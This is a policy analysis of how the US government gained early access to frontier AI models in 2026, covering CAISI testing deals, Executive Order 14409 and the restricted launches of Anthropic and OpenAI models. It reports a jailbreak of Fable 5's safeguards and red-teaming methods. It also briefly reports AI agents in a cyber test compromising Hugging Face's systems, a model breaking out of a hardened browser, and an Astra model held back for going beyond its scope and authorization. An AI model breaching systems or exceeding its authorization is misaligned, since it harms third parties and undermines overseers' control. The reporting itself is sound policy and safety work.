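# A standing government early-access framework for frontier AI models

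## What early access is and how governments came to have it

A standing early-access framework would let a government, and organisations it helps choose, use the most capable AI models before the public can. Its rules would apply before every major launch, whereas in 2026 developers and officials often settled the terms separately for each model. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, have argued for a related change, replacing developers' private, ad hoc decisions about who gets early access with public rules.

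The proposal concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of their time. Only a handful of companies build them. Third Way, a US think tank, says these models can reason through complex problems, write software and power agents, which are programs that use digital tools on their own.

### The stages of a launch

When training ends, the developer has a working model that nobody outside the company can use. The developer then tests it for safety, though some testing also happens during training. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, a call to outside researchers that closed in January 2025, lists several methods: internal tests, external red teaming (invited outsiders attack the model to find out how it fails), and testing by independent organisations and by the US and British government institutes. Around the same time, the developer adds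 safeguards (further training, filters and monitoring) to stop the model from helping with harmful requests.

Some launches then include a limited preview for a small number of customers. Anthropic held one in the spring of 2026 for Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only 50 customers received it, according to Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 76* (2026). The last stage is general availability, when any customer can use the model. A developer may widen access in several steps, skip the preview, or never release the model.

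Early access is any use of the model by a government or a chosen organisation before general availability, so it can fall in the testing stage, in the preview, or in both. Giving testers the model earlier leaves the developer more time to act on what they find, but the model is more likely to change before launch. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download its parameters and the developer cannot take it back, so a late warning is much less useful.

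### Two reasons to let someone in early

One reason for early access is testing, which US officials want to use to identify threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse" before developers deploy the tools widely, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Developers also test for these threats, but Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that tests for national security risks depend on expertise that only government institutes and their partner agencies hold. Microsoft has an interest in good relations with those agencies, but the argument is plausible because judging whether a model's advice on a weapon would work may require information that governments keep secret.

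The other reason is defence. A model that can find a flaw in a banking system is equally useful to the bank and to a thief, so whoever has it first has an advantage. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that Mythos has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some decades old, and that it can discover and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If hospitals, utilities and software makers can use such a model some weeks before attackers can, they have a chance to repair their systems first.

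Testing and defence require different kinds of early access. Testing needs a small team of specialists, often working on a version of the model without its safeguards, and it ends in a judgement about what the model can do. Defence needs many organisations, a model that works well as an everyday tool, and enough time to find flaws and distribute repairs. A month might be ample for testers but far too short for a power company with old equipment. Defence also carries more risk of a leak, because each added organisation is another place where someone could steal or misuse access.

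Besides testing these models and using them to protect hospitals and banks, governments can use them for their own work. The Next Web reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos this way in May 2026, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. An agency that examines a model before launch may also want to use it.

### The agencies

The main US testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is industry's chief federal contact for testing commercial AI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government. Under the 2026 executive order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to bring them into the US framework. The White House's Office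 of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) has led the talks with industry about that framework.

The US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice under the second Trump administration. In June 2025, NIST announced that it would become CAISI (NIST, 2025). NIST's website now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its role as industry's contact point has changed little.

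The office is small for the job. The Next Web put its staff at fewer than 200 in May 2026, compared with tens of thousands of researchers at developers. An Associated Press report that November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST has a draft guide from the centre open for public comment until February 2027. The same Associated Press report, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

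The NSA has meanwhile taken a key role in the voluntary testing programme. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but did not name the participating companies.

### The testing agreements, 2024 to 2026

Government testing before release began as a voluntary arrangement. At the first global AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, governments accepted a role in testing the next generation of models. UK AISI later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). By then, Britain and the United States had agreed to develop safety tests together.

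The first American agreements followed on 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the companies and the institute would also research ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute would work with its British counterpart on suggested safety improvements. The memoranda covered only two companies, and Jackson noted at the time that they had no legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they also made no provision for telling the public what the tests found.

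President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to the institute's creation. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the arrangement continued. Observers expected the renamed office to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it kept testing models, including one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the office the lead on assessments related to national security.

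The pace picked up after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Senior White House officials soon became involved in the question of who should have the model. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that they opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had renegotiated their agreements to fit the Action Plan.

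According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what a model could do. Experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with UK AISI covering high-risk capabilities, the strength of safeguards, and how conversational AI behaves with users in sensitive situations.

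The increase from two developers to five was large, but the list still leaves out Meta and every Chinese company. The Next Web therefore overstated the coverage a little when it described the five as all the major frontier developers.

According to The Next Web, the agreements are not binding contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time. No statute requires testing before release, and CAISI has no power to demand a model or to delay or stop a launch. No legislation establishes CAISI itself, although members of Congress have drafted bills that would. A developer that found a dangerous capability in its own model could legally keep the model from CAISI and release it anyway.

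The Next Web says companies take part because they prefer cooperation to the laws that might replace it, and because the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had shown how a dispute with the government could harm a company. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it fits the timing. British experience suggests that companies may stop cooperating voluntarily where such pressure is weaker. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

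### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after the May agreements. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns protecting computer systems from AI-assisted attack. It instructs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also instructs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

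Section 3 makes three cabinet members responsible for building the early-access framework: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA). They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce (through the director of NIST). They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026.

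They had two things to produce. The first was a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination, after consulting other officials. The second was a voluntary framework, designed with developers, under which a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model;
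2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
3. work with the government to select the trusted partners that will have early access, in order to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The third item clearly serves defence. The second is vaguer, because section 3 doesn't specify what agencies should do with a model during those 30 days. The Congressional Research Service interprets the period as a chance to examine new systems, which is the natural reading. The administration's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead emphasises early access as a way for trusted partners to strengthen cybersecurity.

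The order never mentions CAISI, although the office had already signed agreements with five developers and completed more than 40 evaluations. It gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, only a consulting role. The order does not end the CAISI agreements, so a developer can now have two voluntary channels to the same government. The covered-model threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, while CAISI's evaluators, according to The Next Web, have also tested models for help with biological weapons and for autonomous behaviour that people might struggle to control.

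Under its closing provision, Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The order also gives no one a right they can enforce in court against the government, according to its general provisions, so a company could not use it to sue an agency that kept a model for longer than 30 days. The general provisions also preserve agencies' existing powers under other laws.

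CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, though the administration has not published the text. By then, the government had already shown that it could act outside any voluntary scheme by directing Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the company's most advanced models. By the dates in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, that directive came ten days after the order and three days after Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model.

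## How access was negotiated at each launch in 2026

US officials intervened in three rollouts before the framework became final in August 2026. They objected informally when Anthropic wanted to widen access to Mythos Preview, issued a legal order over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself imposed the first restriction on Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on 7 April, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company still needed better safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security.

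Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It had also been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but it did not say that they had approved the partner list.

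The government also wanted the model, even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on military use of its tools. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House and Anthropic were discussing how to deploy Mythos within the federal government. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a White House meeting that the administration called "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

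Within two weeks, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were worried about security and computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the administration, and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. The NSA was already among the users, and more customers would compete with it for the same machines, so the government may have been protecting its own access as well as limiting other people's.

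Anthropic rejected the point about capacity. A spokesperson said in a statement, "Compute is not a constraint", and added that the company was discussing additional users with the government (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 1 May 2026).

Officials had no licensing power to enforce their objection, but Anthropic did not expand access until 2 June, 56 days after the original announcement and the same day as Executive Order 14409. The expansion was also much larger than the plan they had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the new group at approximately 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the new organisations worked in fields the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of collaboration with its partners, the security industry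 and the US government. That suggests officials had softened their position, though the company didn't explain what had changed.

Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, so even 200 organisations was a small number. It also expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

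### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. When a Fable user asked about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's system passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

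According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. By launch, none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks.

Some officials nevertheless wanted Anthropic to wait. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable off the market voluntarily. The accounts differ on whether officials wanted to stop the launch or reverse it, but in both,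 officials made requests before they gave an order.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, which normally govern what companies may send abroad, to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Critics, including Transformer, argue that Congress did not design export controls for this purpose.

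The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that this was not unusual. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was not neutral, but it named the models, so others can check the comparison. If Anthropic is right, attackers using the technique in Amazon's report lost little in the shutdown that they could not get from other models.

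The jailbreak may not have been the only motive. The official quoted by Axios also said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A better safeguard would address the jailbreak, but the government would still need time to harden those systems.

Anthropic complied and objected on the same evening. It disagreed that a narrow jailbreak should be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that applying that standard across the industry would essentially halt all new frontier releases. It still said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

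During the talks, Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei kept a low profile. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this had helped to reduce friction. On 26 June, 14 days after the directive, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but Fable remained unavailable. Bove puts the group of partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

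The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That order makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than any filter, and it resembles Anthropic's own approach in April.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off. By then the company had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account is the only public source for this verdict, which is a strange one for the old safeguards because their supposed weakness had led another part of the Commerce Department to pull the model.

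Anthropic also made promises about future launches. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give designated agencies earlier access to the model and its safeguards, assign technical staff to help them, and provide computing power for government tests. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks. The law firm Steptoe describes such promises as conditions of Fable's return, but Anthropic presented them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The company had reason to be accommodating because it was preparing to list its shares, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing.

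Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale would have given both sides a shared basis for their arguments in June.

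Under the settlement, Anthropic had by 30 June restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations. It was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was already talking to the government about GPT-5.6 when Fable went offline. By late June it had been previewing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House early that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer.

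On Wednesday 24 June, Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. On Thursday, news broke that ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. The limited preview opened on Friday. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. That may be too strong, given the official's account of trying to get Anthropic to pause its release, but no company was previously known to have agreed to such a request.

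A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that they were treating all models of that calibre the same way. However, in May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described GPT-5.5 as matching Mythos, and OpenAI had released that model without any comparable request becoming public.

OpenAI's own assessment was more reassuring. The company concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of three versions, fell short of the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* acknowledges that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

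About 20 companies had access on 26 June. OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which makes the officials' role sound passive. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance, with OpenAI supplying names and officials giving feedback. Neither the criteria nor the list was public, and Steptoe noted that there was no way to apply to join the list.

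OpenAI cooperated but objected publicly, writing that government approval of this kind should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the limits as the fastest way to get to a wide release while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Altman told staff much the same in a memo and hoped the general launch would follow a couple of weeks later.

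CAISI carried out further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had approved the release of GPT-5.6, and late that night OpenAI announced a launch date. It also began widening the preview globally, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI made the model generally available on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

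The White House disputed that it had cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted", an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, adding that decisions on timing and scope belonged entirely to the companies. This is correct about the executive order, which disclaims any mandatory licence, but it poorly describes the preceding two weeks, when officials vetted the customers and OpenAI held back its general release during government tests.

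Altman was more positive afterwards. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He didn't list the changes there, so it is hard to judge how much the delay improved safety.

The government had about six weeks with GPT-5.6 in some form before its public release, counting the month of previews. That is longer than the 30 days in the executive order, but the two periods may not be comparable. OpenAI wrote that it had previewed its "plans and the models’ capabilities", which could mean that the government received briefings and demonstrations for part of that time rather than testing the models itself.

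By the end of June, Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar promises to work with the government but had very different experiences. The administration's hostility toward Anthropic may explain the difference. The two were already feuding, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the directive reflected safety concerns or dislike of the company. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later weakens that explanation without ruling it out. OpenAI also had the advantage of going second. After seeing the Commerce Department turn off a competitor's product, it agreed to limits before its public launch, so it had no launch to reverse.

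### Launches after the framework was final

The next major launches came in September, about a month after the framework became final. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and reserved Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, the same division as in June.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

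OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. Some of the delay followed an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and it paused certain larger training runs of future versions for longer. The added work had an effect in OpenAI's own tests, where Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

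OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It first gave access to a limited number of customers in Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity research, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*. OpenAI offered participants $1 billion in credits to help government agencies, utilities and other essential services defend themselves. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to receive the model over the following week, according to Horne (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to a wider set of defenders later.

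In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI attributed the delay and the limits to its own policy and mentioned no government review. However, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it.

In June, the government asked for customer-by-customer limits on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had rated below its Critical level. OpenAI rated Astra above that level but described only limits of its own. The reason for the difference is unclear. Officials may have reviewed Astra under the new framework without either side announcing it, or they may have been satisfied with what OpenAI had already decided. Outsiders cannot work out from the rules what should have happened, because the framework's text is unpublished and its threshold is classified.

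OpenAI went further later that month and cancelled the release of a newer Astra model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI made the decision itself, which shows that a developer can hold back a nearly ready model without a government order.

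Anthropic meanwhile made its restricted access more routine. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, and qualifying security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Project Glasswing's members are moving into a tier called Specialized Access. The tiers will also cover new models, so security teams no longer need a place on a new list at each launch.

### The launches compared

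The table lists Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately because the government released them on different dates. The length of each restriction is counted from its start.

| Launch | Notice given | Stated reason | Length of restriction | Who chose the users | How the restriction ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic announced its own limits at launch | Powerful cyber capabilities; safeguards not ready | 63 days until Fable 5, the first public model of its class | Anthropic, though officials opposed an expansion in April | Anthropic released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards |
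| Fable 5, 9 June | None: the order took effect at once, though officials had reportedly sought a pause | National security; a reported way around safeguards | 19 days | Nobody had access | Commerce lifted controls after Anthropic added a new filter |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | Same order as Fable 5 | Same as Fable 5 | 14 days until approval for some US organisations; longer for other partners | Anthropic at launch; the government approved the group that returned first | Partial approval on 26 June, then the end of controls on 30 June |
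| GPT-5.6, 26 June | About a month of talks; the request became public one day before the preview | Cyber capabilities similar to those of Mythos | 13 days | OpenAI proposed names and the government cleared them | General release after CAISI testing; the White House denied giving permission |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI announced its own limits two days before launch | OpenAI's Critical rating for cybersecurity | Several weeks' delay, then a staged release planned over about a week | OpenAI | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient, but kept limits on advanced cyber work |

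## The case for standing rules and the case against

Debates about early access often merge two questions. One is whether a government should see a model before the public does. The other is whether officials should set the terms in advance or decide them separately for each launch, as they did in the spring and summer of 2026.

Ball and Frazier (*Kicking the Tires*, 2026) favour early access on known terms. They want developers to volunteer new models to CAISI for a set period, perhaps two or three weeks before launch, and they doubt that existing law would let the president make this compulsory. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), Meta rejects review before release but proposes giving the government partly trained models, and staff to help, during training. Anthropic goes much further and proposes an agency that could test models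 and block dangerous ones. Early access does not require the power to block, since an agency can test a model without having the right to stop its launch.

Among these developers, then, the dispute is less about whether the government should see models early than about the terms.

### The risks of private selection

The May 2026 paper that four Comcast employees wrote for Aspen Digital is also mostly about terms. They propose public rules called "Responsible Advanced Access" and describe three risks of letting developers choose early users on their own.

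A developer that chooses its own early-access partners may leave gaps in security coverage, with whole sectors left out until attackers have similar tools. Communications networks, power grids, industrial controls and financial platforms run on different hardware and software, and no single company knows all of it. Anthropic's first group of Mythos Preview users had such gaps. But Anthropic filled some of them itself in June, after officials had opposed an earlier expansion, so government involvement does not automatically widen coverage.

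The paper also warns that early access can distort the market, because it lets one company secure its systems before a rival can, and customers may favor the company that got access first. If the criteria are secret, the rival can't tell whether it lost out because of "risk, relevance, or relationships", and over time it stops trusting the developer and the whole process. Government involvement doesn't solve this by itself either, since officials cleared the companies in the GPT-5.6 preview using unpublished criteria.

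The remaining risk is that, without coordination, developers release capabilities faster than defenders can adapt to them. Ball and Frazier share this worry and point out that developers know what a model can do weeks or months before small businesses, nonprofits and local governments have a real chance to prepare. As an example of what is coming, they cite UK AISI's finding that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours.

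This danger would remain even if a developer chose its partners perfectly. It supports early access itself, which gives defenders a head start. The coverage and market arguments are about who should write the terms of that access and whether anyone else should be able to read them.

Comcast has an interest in the paper's proposals. It runs communications networks, so it would be a strong candidate for access under the proposed criteria, which favour organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety. The paper also names existing industry councils as places to coordinate access, and two of its four authors hold posts on the communications industry's council. It recommends that governments consider legal protection and, at times, funding for the repairs. This doesn't make the coverage argument wrong, but a rural hospital or a small software company might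 write different criteria.

### Coordinated disclosure as the model

The authors borrow their idea from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the routine that security researchers and software companies follow when someone finds a new flaw. It usually works like this:

1. A researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the company that makes the software, or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
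2. The company confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The company writes a patch while the researcher keeps the details secret. The two sides agree on a publication date, and researchers often set a deadline so that the company can't ignore the report.
4. The company releases the patch, and one or both sides publish a description of the flaw.
5. Users install the patch. Attackers can read the description too, so anyone who delays runs a risk.

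Before this, as Aspen Digital recounts, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, on mailing lists such as BugTraq or in the magazine *Phrack*. Some companies denied that the flaws existed, and others tried to punish or censor the people who found them. Carnegie Mellon's centre opened in the late 1980s, similar teams followed elsewhere, and over time they developed their practices into international standards. Researchers gained legal protection, and companies began paying for reports through bug bounties.

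The authors believe these norms sped up security work by aligning incentives and reducing panic. They give no figures, but the mechanism is plausible because a researcher who expects a fix and perhaps a payment, instead of a lawsuit, has good reason to report privately.

### Where the analogy fails

Once most users have installed a patch, knowing about the flaw it fixes is of little use to an attacker. But a model that was good at finding flaws before launch is just as good afterwards, and people can use it on software that didn't exist during the early-access period. Early access therefore yields only the repairs that defenders managed to make in time, and doesn't make the model itself any safer to release.

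This difference arguably makes a head start more valuable. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, criticises the idea that defenders will be fine as long as they have the same model as attackers. If everyone starts at once, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. AI also eases the shortage of talent that used to limit attackers. Some people expect strong AI to favour defence eventually, but the blogger doubts it and adds that defenders would still have to get through the period before then. The same reasoning applies to each more capable model, which favours a process that developers and defenders can reuse.

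Disclosure also offers little help in choosing who should have access. A bug report goes to the company that made the faulty software, because that company can fix it. A frontier model could help almost any organisation that writes or runs software, so someone has to choose which ones get access, and that choice raises suspicions of favouritism. The recipients also get a general-purpose tool, much more than a description of one flaw.

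The comparison works better for safeguards. A user who finds a jailbreak can report it privately, and the developer can fix it before the details spread. OpenAI has such a process for GPT-5.6. Staff reproduce a new jailbreak, rate it, fix it and add it to their continuing tests. Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to a similar fix. But private reporting is of little use for open-weight models.

The analogy holds mainly for process. Rules for disclosing flaws can be public while the flaws themselves stay secret, and access rules could work the same way.

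### What developers need to know in advance

Another argument for fixed terms is predictability, which would matter even if officials always chose well. In FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model cleared. He thought even the administration did not know what standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

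Ball published this on 26 June, the day OpenAI opened its restricted preview of GPT-5.6. He was still at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, and had previously advised the Trump administration on AI. Eight days earlier, his colleagues Graves and Bodach (2026) had announced in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* that he would join OpenAI on 6 July, so he was about to work for a company that the policy was restricting. But he held this view before the restriction, having called the executive order a de facto licensing regime when the president signed it.

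People with different interests complained about the lack of clear rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and that businesses could not plan without them. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, written after the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, is sympathetic to government control of such models but criticises officials for acting with no specific authority and no concrete thresholds. Some in the industry missed Biden-style regulation, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

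The signals Anthropic received before it launched Fable show the problem. Ball lists them in *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. David Sacks suggested that Anthropic had a habit of crying wolf about safety. He later praised OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 widely available, although he considered it about as capable as Mythos. Then the executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. A company that took all this at face value would have launched, as Anthropic did. Ball also blames Anthropic, which he thinks was naive to rely on the order's text while in open conflict with the administration. Caution may have been sound advice in June, but if developers need a good relationship with the administration to know whether they can launch, they can't learn much from the written policy.

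It was also unclear whom a developer should ask. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A standing framework could at least name one office to deal with developers.

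Delay and uncertainty are separate complaints, although developers often make both at once. Ball argues, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Fixed terms would reduce the uncertainty of improvised access, but they would not solve the problem of delay and could make it worse. A guaranteed 30-day review would be easier to plan for than OpenAI's 13-day preview, but it could cost more if it began only when the model was otherwise ready. The cost of delay is therefore an argument against long government access of any kind, including access under fixed terms.

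### Leverage over developers and speech

The most serious objection to a permanent scheme is that a future government could abuse it. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, cites China as a warning. Beijing began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public generative AI services in 2023. By Loesel's account, officials designed light requirements at first, then began withholding approval until a model's politics satisfied them.

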